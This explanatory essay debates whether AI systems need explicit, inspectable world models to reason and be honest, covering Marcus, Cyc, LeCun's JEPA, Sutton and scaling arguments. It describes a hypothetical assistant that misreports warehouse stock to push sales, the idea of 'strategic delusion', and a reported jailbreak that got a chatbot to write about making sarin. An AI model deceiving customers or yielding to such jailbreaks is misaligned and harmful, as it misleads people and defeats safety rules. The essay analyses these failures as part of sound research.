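# Whether AI systems need explicit world models to be honest and to reason about the world

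## What a world model is, and what it is to be honest

A world model is whatever in an AI system represents the state of some part of the world or predicts how that state will change. The idea is older than the field. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Programmers later built such models into their software by hand. Chatbot developers instead trained a network on enormous amounts of text, without building in a world model. Researchers disagree over whether such a system can reason dependably and tell the truth, or whether it first needs an explicit world model that people can inspect and correct.

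The dispute matters to anyone who acts on an answer without checking it. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times ran a summer reading list that named real authors, but many of the books it credited to them did not exist. Lawyers have also filed briefs citing nonexistent cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, attributes both errors to missing world models. The system behind the reading list may have had no correct record of what the authors had written, or it may have had one and produced something else. A reader could not tell which from the list. These faults need different fixes, but much of the argument about world models and honesty fails to distinguish them.

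Some machinery first. A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers (weights), that developers train to predict text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Over a whole sequence, the network learns to estimate

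p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

that is, the probability of each token given all those before it. Developers usually train the network further to answer questions and follow instructions. When someone asks it something, it computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to any world beyond the text. But the text describes events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that a network may come to represent some of these in the course of learning to predict it.

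### Three things called a world model

A "world model" can mean a representation of the current state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images of a living room into motor commands. The network contains and uses a world model if its intermediate activations (the numbers it computes between image and command) encode the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and it uses that position to compute the robot's next movement.

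Their definition makes this exact. Let α be the observation that turns the world into input, f₁ the part of the network that turns input into activations, and φ the mapping from the real room to the floor plan. The activations contain a world model if there is a function g such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Reading the activations with g gives the same result as looking at the room and marking the robot's place on the plan. Both g and φ have to be simple (g might be linear, for instance), since a complicated enough g could do the modelling itself. Li and colleagues do not require the network to foresee anything, and they do not accept good performance as proof of a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

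In robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward), "world model" more often means a predictor of the next state. Given the current state s and an action a, it estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′. A system can use these predictions to test an action in the model before taking it in the world. Ha and Schmidhuber did much to popularise the term with *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network to form a compressed representation of a simulated environment in space and time, and then trained a small controller to choose actions using that representation.

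A model can represent the present well without predicting the future well, and vice versa. *Understanding World or Predicting Future* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature by which of the two a model is meant to do. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a video generator may produce realistic futures and still lose track of what is out of sight or of what causes what. A model that represents the present accurately and compactly may still generate poor images.

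The term "world model" also covers a stored body of facts, such as which author wrote which book. Ding and colleagues refer to the "world knowledge" latent in language models. Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of entities in some slice of the world, and he counts a database of people's addresses and telephone numbers as an example.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, has proposed ranking models by the questions they can answer. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, illustrates his scale with models of the solar system. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow relative to the Earth. An orrery, a model with moving planets, shows both. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five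 per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. The claim that a language model "has a world model" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which questions the model can answer.

### Explicit is not the same as symbolic

Explicit and implicit world models differ in how people can access them. An explicit world model has a form that someone can locate, read and update item by item, such as a database, the array in which a chess program stores the position, or a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects). An implicit world model is spread across a network's weights and activations, and researchers have to recover it by analysis or infer it from behaviour.

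Symbolic and neural systems differ in how they compute. A symbolic system applies stated rules to discrete symbols and variables, as logic and ordinary program code do. A neural network computes with weights learned in training. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with symbolic parts such as code, solvers or databases.

Early explicit models were also symbolic and hand-written, which may be why people confuse the three properties. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks using a hand-crafted model of a miniature block world. Quanta Magazine reports that such models could not cope with more realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on explicit representations altogether.

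But an explicit model doesn't have to be written by a programmer. Suppose an algorithm analyses years of sales records and, given suitable assumptions about the data, concludes that cold weather raises heater sales and that heater sales lower the stock of heaters. It can output this as a graph with three nodes and two arrows, and anyone can read the graph, dispute an arrow and delete it. Conversely, the look-up program for noughts and crosses is ordinary symbolic code but contains no model of the board.

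A next-state predictor built into a reinforcement-learning agent is also an awkward case. As Li and colleagues point out, engineers know exactly where this model is because they put it there. But if the predictor is a neural network, they still cannot read or correct it entry by entry. So the failure of hand-written block worlds is evidence against writing explicit models by hand, but it leaves open whether a system could learn them.

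### Belief, honesty and truthfulness

A system's belief is what it represents as true and uses as true, whatever it says. (What a network would need in order to have beliefs at all is a disputed matter.) Honesty is agreement between what a system asserts and what it believes. Truthfulness is agreement between what it asserts and how the world is. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards to govern what AI systems state, put the distinction into logical form and added a third property, "undeluded", for the beliefs themselves. For every statement S:

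- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and free from delusion is also truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A system that believes nothing and states nothing would count as honest, free from delusion and truthful, so Evans and colleagues want developers to also raise the chance that a system states a truth when someone asks for it. They use "truthful" loosely, for a system that rarely states falsehoods, because hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong, but they use "honest" strictly because it may be possible to build a fully honest system.

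An untruthful answer can thus have either of two sources, which *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls capability failure and dishonesty. Most tests of truthfulness only compare the answer with the facts, so they cannot distinguish the two. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes incompetence from dishonesty, but cautions that the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

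Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. If a system attaches 80 per cent confidence to a thousand statements and about 800 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. Evans and colleagues count calibration as part of truthfulness in a broad sense, along with not using true statements to mislead. Calibration differs from honesty as defined above, because a system might sincerely report its confidence and still be overconfident.

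"Hallucination" has the least settled meaning of these words. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. In research on summarisation, it came to cover anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With chatbots, it usually means a fluent statement that is factually wrong. These uses share the idea of a false statement presented as fact without support from the world or the source. Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on which of those two it is checked against. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but counts as a hallucination when checked against the passage.

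Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to name a "reference world model", which may be a document, a database or an official record, and to state which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Evaluators judge the system's output against this reference, which need not correspond to anything inside the system.

### The warehouse and its ledger

Suppose a wholesaler runs an assistant built on a language model. When customers ask how many boxes of hinges the warehouse holds, the assistant looks up the number in the stock ledger and replies. The ledger is an explicit world model because a clerk can find the entry for hinges and change it. The assistant also relies on the ledger to place reorders, so it uses the entry as true, and we can treat the entry as its belief. The warehouse holds 40 boxes.

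If the ledger shows 40 boxes and the assistant reports 40, the report is honest and true. Now suppose the wholesaler has rewarded the assistant for quick sales, and it has picked up a habit of reporting 20 boxes fewer than the ledger shows, because customers order sooner when stock looks short. The assistant now reports 20 when the ledger shows 40, so its report is false even though the ledger is correct.

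Next, a clerk enters a delivery of 20 boxes twice, so the ledger shows 60 when the shelf holds 40. An assistant that passes on the ledger entry is honest when it reports 60, even though the number is wrong. The assistant with the selling habit subtracts 20 and reports 40. Its report is true but still dishonest, because the assistant itself works from the figure of 60 and will reorder accordingly.

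| Ledger entry (shelf holds 40) | Report | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (right) | 40 (faithful) | Yes | Yes |
| 40 (right) | 20 (unfaithful) | No | No |
| 60 (wrong) | 60 (faithful) | Yes | No |
| 60 (wrong) | 40 (unfaithful) | No | Yes |

The true but dishonest report depends on a coincidence. If the clerk's mistake had been 30 boxes, the same habit would have produced a report of 50, which is neither honest nor true. Evans and colleagues hold that a fully truthful system is *almost* guaranteed to be honest, and the "almost" has to allow for lucky reports like this one. Such luck is less likely to last as the number of statements grows. On a single item, however, a stock-taker who only checked the reports against the shelf would pass the assistant that misreports a wrong ledger and fail the one that reports it faithfully.

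Correcting the double entry brings the ledger back to 40. The faithful assistant then reports 40, but the assistant with the selling habit reports 20, whereas before the correction it reported 40 by luck. Retraining that assistant to report the ledger's number makes it report 40 when the ledger is correct. But retraining doesn't remove the double entry, so if nobody has fixed the ledger, the assistant will honestly report the wrong number, 60. Giving customers the right number every time therefore requires both a correct ledger, which fixes mistaken belief, and a faithful report, which fixes dishonesty.

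Calibration partly helps while the ledger is still faulty. If recounts show that one entry in ten is wrong, the assistant can report 60 boxes of hinges and add that such figures are right about nine times in ten. That confidence would be accurate across many items, even though the figure for hinges is wrong.

Checking only honesty has its own drawback. If an auditor compares the assistant's reports only with the ledger, a manager who wants stock to look plentiful has a reason to pad the ledger. The assistant then passes every check while misinforming every customer. Evans and colleagues call the general problem "strategic delusion", in which a system under a strict honesty rule has an incentive to believe false statements that bring rewards. That is one reason they prefer truthfulness as a public standard. The other is that an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without first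 settling what a machine believes. In the warehouse, anyone can find the assistant's belief by opening the ledger, but a language model answering from its weights alone has no such record to open.

Marcus holds that AI systems will keep making things up and failing at reasoning until they have explicit, stable models of the world to consult and update. Others expect a large enough network to form an adequate model by itself, and expect training to make its reports honest too. Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022) argues that such a model might form this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a third proposal, which is to train a predictor that estimates how probable statements about the world are, without regard to the effects of its answers.

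## The case for explicit, symbolic world models

Most software represents its subject in data structures that a programmer can find and name. A video game stores a map, the characters' positions and the player's inventory, and a word processor stores the document. Marcus argues in his June 2025 essay that much of what goes wrong with language models comes from abandoning this practice.

### Marcus's argument

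Marcus wants a persistent, updatable world model that people can trust, even if it is incomplete. He finds such models in animals as well as programs. A wandering ant updates its estimate of its position as it goes, so it can head directly home. Alan Turing's 1949 chess program, which he designed before he had a machine to run it on, updated its record of the board after every move. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also says that AI has used world models since the 1950s and that several of its subfields depend on them entirely.

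Marcus then compares how databases and language models store facts. A clerk can find Mr Thompson's row in a database and change his address, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that holds everything it has learned about him, or to the procedure that revises it when something changes. Marcus grants that language models contain a great deal of knowledge, in some ways more than any person. But he says they reconstruct each answer from scattered bits of text, and subtle differences in context can change the result.

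His first conclusion is that hallucination is inherent in the design of chatbots. A system with reliable access to a catalogue of authors and their books, which the Library of Congress could supply, would not have invented book titles for the Chicago Sun-Times. He regards web search as only a partial workaround, since a chatbot may not reliably use the information it has.

The second conclusion concerns safety. Anthropic's standing instructions to its model Claude forbid it to help anyone make chemical weapons. Yet Adam Gleave reported that a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such rules, produced page after page on making sarin gas. Marcus argues that this happened because Claude cannot connect the words of the rule with a model of human biology or of the conversation it is in. This is less convincing than the argument about hallucination, because a chemist with an excellent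 model of nerve agents could still tell someone how to make them. A better world model might help a system recognise that a request falls under the rule, but it would not by itself make the system follow the rule.

A language model clearly contains no database, but it may still contain an adequate world model, because an implicit model isn't stored in a place anyone can point to. To argue that it doesn't, Marcus cites the systems' mistakes, such as illegal chess moves, and how little researchers have found inside them, though he accepts one solid result, for the board game Othello. He also mentions work by Jiahai Feng, Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argued that language models can encode small sets of simple propositions faithfully but not decode them faithfully. If they are right, the network contains the right information but doesn't reliably express it. Marcus expects encoding to fail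 too as the propositions grow more numerous and complex, but he calls this an intuition.

### Harry Shearer's birthplace

One error shows the mechanism he has in mind. The actor Harry Shearer, born and raised in Los Angeles, sent Marcus an AI-written biography that called him British. It also gave the wrong name for his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* and credited him with a part in *Jaws*. The correct birthplace was on the first screen of his Wikipedia page. (Marcus blamed Google's AI Overviews in May and ChatGPT in June, but his argument doesn't depend on which it was.)

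In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus compares the output to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made text. The blanks here are a person, a nationality, a profession and something the person is known for. The network has learned that Shearer's name occurs near words for actors, comedians and musicians. Many people in those groups are British, so "British" often occurs near the same words. "British actor" therefore becomes a likely way to continue a sentence about Shearer, even though he is not British.

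A database stores facts about Shearer separately from facts about similar people, so if his record gives Los Angeles as his birthplace, adding ten thousand British comedians doesn't change it. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) had already complained that nearly all work on neural networks lacked such records for individuals. In *Humans versus Machines*, he adds that the process that lets language models generalise also makes them hallucinate. He wants a system that treats facts as "first-class citizens".

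Guessing from similar cases is useful when we have no information about the individual. Someone who hears that a newly discovered animal has eight legs may reasonably guess that others of its species do too. This becomes a problem when a system can't distinguish such a guess from a recorded fact.

Marcus inferred this mechanism from the output, without examining the network. He adds that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American the next. Its answers could vary this way if the system reconstructs the fact each time, but also if the network holds the right fact and sometimes fails to retrieve it.

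### What Cyc offers

If language models lack records and rules that people can read, one remedy is to write them by hand. Doug Lenat led the longest such attempt, a project called Cyc. Lenat and Marcus (2023) place it at the opposite extreme from language models in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Over four decades, a team of about 50 people wrote tens of millions of statements of common sense in a formal logic and built programs to reason with them.

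The Cyc team looked for things that writers take for granted. In the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head is the horse's. So a Cyc author records that horses have heads and barns don't, and then generalizes the first statement as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads". Almost all such rules are defaults that allow exceptions.

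Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? One of the rules Cyc could draw on says that people love their children:

∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y)).

The program supposes that the person is *not* smiling and looks for a contradiction:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so this person loves the daughter.
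2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and anyone who sees an event knows who did what. The person therefore knows that someone they love has accomplished something.
3. That makes people happy, and happy people smile.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so the program concludes that the person is smiling.

Cyc's list of steps also serves as its explanation. It records the source of every fact and rule used, so a reader who doubts the answer can find the faulty premise. But because the premises are only probable, so is the conclusion. If an argument needed ten independent premises and each held 95 per cent of the time, all ten would hold only about 60 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong.

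Cyc also handles contradictions explicitly. When someone enters a new statement, a tool shows them any existing knowledge that seems to conflict with it. Often both statements are true in different contexts, so the person assigns each to its own context. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real world. When arguments conflict within a context, Cyc collects those for and against a conclusion and applies rules to decide which to prefer. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, and most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific rule and concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque.

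Speed was a harder problem for Cyc. Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row fell back on its general theorem prover and timed out, and that the team switched the prover off about ten years before the paper. Cyc now uses over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. When Cyc finds no argument, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Lenat and Marcus draw on this experience to list 16 requirements for a trustworthy general AI. It should explain its answers and trace them to their sources. It should be able to deduce, generalise from examples, draw analogies and infer the best explanation. It should model what other people know and handle distinctions such as "some" versus "every" and "hopes" versus "believes". It should revise its conclusions, weigh arguments for and against, keep contexts apart and recognise the limits of its knowledge. It should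 also follow explicit ethical principles, work fast enough, have the language and physical abilities its task needs, and know a great deal.

Several items on Lenat and Marcus's list bear directly on truthfulness. A system that revises a belief may need to tell people that it is retracting an earlier answer, and it should not present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported claim. But Lenat and Marcus put "not lying" under ethics, separately from knowledge and reasoning, so even on their own list a good world model does not make a system honest.

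### Joining symbols to networks

Lenat and Marcus propose combining language models with Cyc rather than replacing them. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that chatbots converse better and faster. In their proposal, Cyc would test a language model's statements and reject false ones. It could also generate, as training text, millions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model would translate English into Cyc's logic.

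Lenat and Marcus's own trial shows how hard it is to translate English into Cyc's language. They asked GPT-3 to translate the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked nearly right at first, but it had the *date* touching the object, and nothing stood for "you". A reasoner given this formula could make no mistakes and still answer the wrong question. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts with less effort than it would need to translate unaided. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but a hybrid system still depends on accurate translation.

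The wider programme is neurosymbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) survey its history and argue that AI needs more than larger networks, which they say still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. They consider neurosymbolic systems the most promising route for applications that need structured knowledge, explanations and trust, though they call the field a "broad church" with many possible designs. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, define the field more narrowly, requiring symbolic structures with well-defined meanings to take a direct part in learning or inference. The chess program Stockfish, one of Marcus's examples, seems to meet this requirement, because its neural network evaluates positions while ordinary code tracks the board and generates the possible moves.

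A similar division of labour is possible in agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) defines an agent's world model as the information it maintains about its task, environment, tools and own abilities. If the agent keeps this information outside the network, developers can inspect it when the agent fails. One of the paper's tests is whether an agent that asserts something early in a task still asserts it later, unless new information has come in, which is close to what Marcus means by stability. The paper also distinguishes having a memory from using it, because an agent can have an adequate store and still fail to reconcile new information with it. It proposes measurements and leaves the experiments to later work.

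### LeCun's world models without symbols

Yann LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models are not enough and that AI needs world models, but he wants machines to learn those models from data such as video. LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, founded AMI Labs to build such systems. In October 2026, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* quoted him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world is not. His evidence is that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can learn to drive itself as quickly as a teenager learns to drive.

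In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. It should make the prediction in an abstract representation space, often called a latent space, where lists of numbers represent whatever matters in a scene. He excludes video generators and detailed simulators. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall once the hand lets go, but not in which direction. Predicting every pixel of the next frame is therefore impossible, and LeCun says he spent about ten years failing at it.

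His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder f turns an observation oₜ into a representation zₜ = f(oₜ). A predictor μ then estimates the next representation from the current one and an action:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ μ(zₜ, aₜ).

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Training also rewards representations that carry information, because otherwise the encoder could represent every scene identically, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted outcomes meet its goal without breaching its safety limits.

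LeCun grants that language models work well for coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Marcus wants symbols to have a much larger role. According to the radio programme Marketplace, he argues that people should partly program the rules of the world into AI systems. He also doubts that a function that predicts the next state will be enough for general intelligence, and wants representations of particular entities and their properties. Engineers can identify the predictor in a JEPA, but they can't open it and correct a fact such as Harry Shearer's birthplace. LeCun's lecture lists persistent factual memory as another part of the systems he wants to build, so he need not expect the predictor to store such facts.

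LeCun's group has since shown a limit on what a predictor can learn from observation. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku consider a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. They prove that a model trained only on what happened cannot in general determine where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current, however large the model is and however much data it has. Suppose that an event's outcome under action A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that its outcome under action B is either always the same or always one minus that number. If each event involves only one action, both possibilities generate identical data. But when the outcome under A is 0.9, the first possibility implies 0.9 under B and the second implies 0.1.

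An assumption about physics fills the gap. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, then changing the action shifts the outcome by nearly the same amount whatever the disturbance. So the model can take the observed outcome and add its own predicted difference between the two actions:

ẑₜ₊₁(a′) = zₜ₊₁ + μ(zₜ, a′) − μ(zₜ, aₜ).

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres north on average if it heads north, and 10 metres east if it heads east. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. Adding that 3-metre drift to the prediction for heading east gives an estimate of about 13 metres east in the same current. With this correction, the model explained 86–96 per cent of the variation in the true alternative outcomes in four simulated environments, up from 38–46 per cent. The correction fails when the disturbance scales the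 action's effect, as a worn motor does.

The researchers had to supply an assumption that the data could not, which Marcus might take as support for building in rules. But the need for an assumption doesn't favor symbolic models over neural ones. An algorithm that inferred an explicit causal graph from the same data would face the same ambiguity, and a neural predictor works well once someone supplies the assumption.

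### Objections and replies

Rodney Brooks argued against explicit models, in words quoted by Quanta Magazine, that "the world is its own best model" and that explicit representations "simply get in the way". A robot that can look at the table does not need a stored copy of it, which might be out of date. This argument is strong when the relevant part of the world is in view and a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for Marcus's ant, which has to get home from wherever it has wandered, and for a pedestrian, who cannot safely test what a train will do and so has to predict it. It also applies poorly to questions of fact, such as those about Shearer's birth, which a machine cannot observe and can only look up in a record. Wikipedia, which Marcus calls "a pretty good model of the world", is one such record, maintained by people.

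The obvious objection to Cyc is the labor needed to build it. Lenat and Marcus put the work at 2,000 person-years, and larger teams generally got less done in total. They reply that one general rule can replace a great many facts. For example, Cyc would need about 10,000² = 100 million separate rules to distinguish a moose from a mouse and every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, its developers linked it to the standard biological classification and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one lies inside the other. Cyc can derive trillions of conclusions from such rules, but that figure doesn't measure how many of people's questions it can answer.

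Cyc's main selling point is that people can inspect its reasoning, but outsiders have had little opportunity to do so. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which builds on Lenat and Marcus's list of desiderata, describes Cyc's reception outside its own company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

Some knowledge may also be impossible to write down. Lenat and Marcus say that one could state endless facts about a single car accident, and that it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. They answer the first difficulty with defaults and contexts, which let people leave most details unstated. Marcus's insistence that a model need not be complete also helps with this difficulty. For the look of a cat, the natural answer is a hybrid that leaves perception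 to a neural network, but then an important part of the system's world model will be implicit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more generally that hand-built knowledge loses in the long run to learning methods that can use more computing power.

Finally, a database can be wrong. If Shearer's record listed London as his birthplace, a system that consulted it would call him British every time, whereas a language model might sometimes be right. Defenders of explicit models can reply that such an error is easier to trace and repair, because someone can find the entry, see where it came from, and fix every answer that relies on it with one correction. But someone first has to notice the mistake. A sound reasoner will not detect it unless the false entry conflicts with something else in the database, and a formal guarantee that each step is valid does not ensure that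 the premises are true.

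## The case for learned models and trained honesty

Marcus's opponents claim that a network trained on a demanding enough task will form whatever model of the world the task requires, without anyone building one in. They also claim that once the network represents what is true, further training can make it report what it represents. These claims need separate arguments, because one could accept that networks learn good models and still doubt that training makes them honest.

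### Errors that later models stopped making

In January 2020 Marcus published some simple prompts that GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model, got wrong. When told that someone had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 said there were five. Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of these prompts on an updated GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had fixed the model's answers to the published ones.

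Alexander then tested the newer version on six prompts that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used against the original GPT-3, and gave it four and a half points out of six. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* later reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

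In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander argues that such errors are a poor guide to what larger networks will do. GPT-2 had roughly a billion weights and GPT-3 roughly a hundred billion. He suggests a hundred trillion for the brain, though he calls that figure irresponsible. If a network a thousand times smaller than a brain reasons worse than a person, that is weak evidence that a brain-sized one would too. This is a version of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that networks gain new abilities as they are trained with more data and computing power. Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after GPT-3 appeared.

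Marcus treats world-modelling as a specific ability that language models lack. Alexander thinks that people have only messy patterns of thought, which approximate a world model when they work well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent to GPT-3's 63, and nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she was missing a part of her brain. He also cites an interview in which the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he had not seen.

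If people build formal reasoning out of predictive pattern-matching, with help from schooling and concentration, a network trained to predict might do the same. Alexander gave something like this about a 50% chance.

Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answered that human error is the wrong standard. People are bad at arithmetic, but nobody should get credit for building a machine that makes arithmetic mistakes. That is a good reply if the question is whether we can rely on the machine. It gives less support to the claim that a system lacks a world model because it makes mistakes, since the five-year-old makes similar mistakes and presumably has one, though this is only one child. Marcus also protested that he had offered the failures as evidence, never as proof. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 per cent, and that it needs symbol manipulation at 80 per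 cent. Alexander's forecasts implied 60 and 34 per cent.

As Marcus reports in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Davis noticed a flaw in the retests. Alexander retested only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could not have found any on which the newer one did worse. Language models' output is also partly random, which alone can make old failures seem to go away. A model with an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly will fail about ten, and if the same model tries those ten again, it will get about five right. When Davis reran the full set of questions from his article with Marcus, he found a smaller improvement than Alexander had, with fewer absurd answers but some backsliding.

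Even a real improvement doesn't show what caused it. Alexander concedes this with the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot that would answer "Hello" with "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A second version might fix that and still have nothing like human intelligence. Marcus expected that as some failures were fixed, others would appear elsewhere. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had just raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months.

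Learning more patterns should help a system mainly with problems that resemble its training text, while a better model of the world should also help it with unfamiliar ones. To tell the two apart, researchers would need new problems, written after training and chosen before anyone saw the answers. Alexander's variations on Marcus's prompts were a small step toward such a test.

### Sutton's objection to built-in structure

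Alexander's argument suggests that hand-built models may be unnecessary. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that they do harm in the long run. He thinks the same sequence has recurred throughout the history of AI: researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it.

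A chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount. With a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.

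Sutton concludes that developers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, not ready-made ideas about space, objects or symmetries. That rules out much of what Marcus wants. Sutton has not softened his position since. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes him as saying in 2025 that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

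But a chess program can't search without an exact record of the board and the legal moves. The program that beat Kasparov had both, and it stood out for how deeply it searched. So the chess example is evidence against relying on human insight in place of search, not against keeping an explicit model of the position. Sutton's case is stronger where nobody can write down the rules, as with what a cat looks like or most of common sense. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who is happy to use symbolic methods where they help her robots, told Nature that Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

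There is also evidence that symbolic parts reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling at MIT, built a system that uses a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while hers needed a tenth as many and still reached 92 per cent with a hundredth. These figures are consistent with Sutton's view that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. The reduction matters most where developers cannot keep collecting more examples, as is the case for many robots.

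### Information and computation

Some researchers go further and say that a system without a world model cannot really be reasoning at all. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reply that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps. From an input x, the system passes through a series of states,

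s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁).

It chooses each operation fₜ based on the current state and stops at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. The number of steps therefore depends on the problem.

A standard language model can't run a search of unlimited length while computing a single token, because it has a fixed number of layers. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results and using them as input for later steps. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealised model allowed t steps of writing can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

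This definition does not mention the physical world. A proof or a logic puzzle comes with its own rules, and a system can search for the answer without knowing how objects fall. When a task does require knowledge of the world, Nwadike and colleagues say a system can learn much of it from text. They accept that robots and other embodied systems often need world models to perform well.

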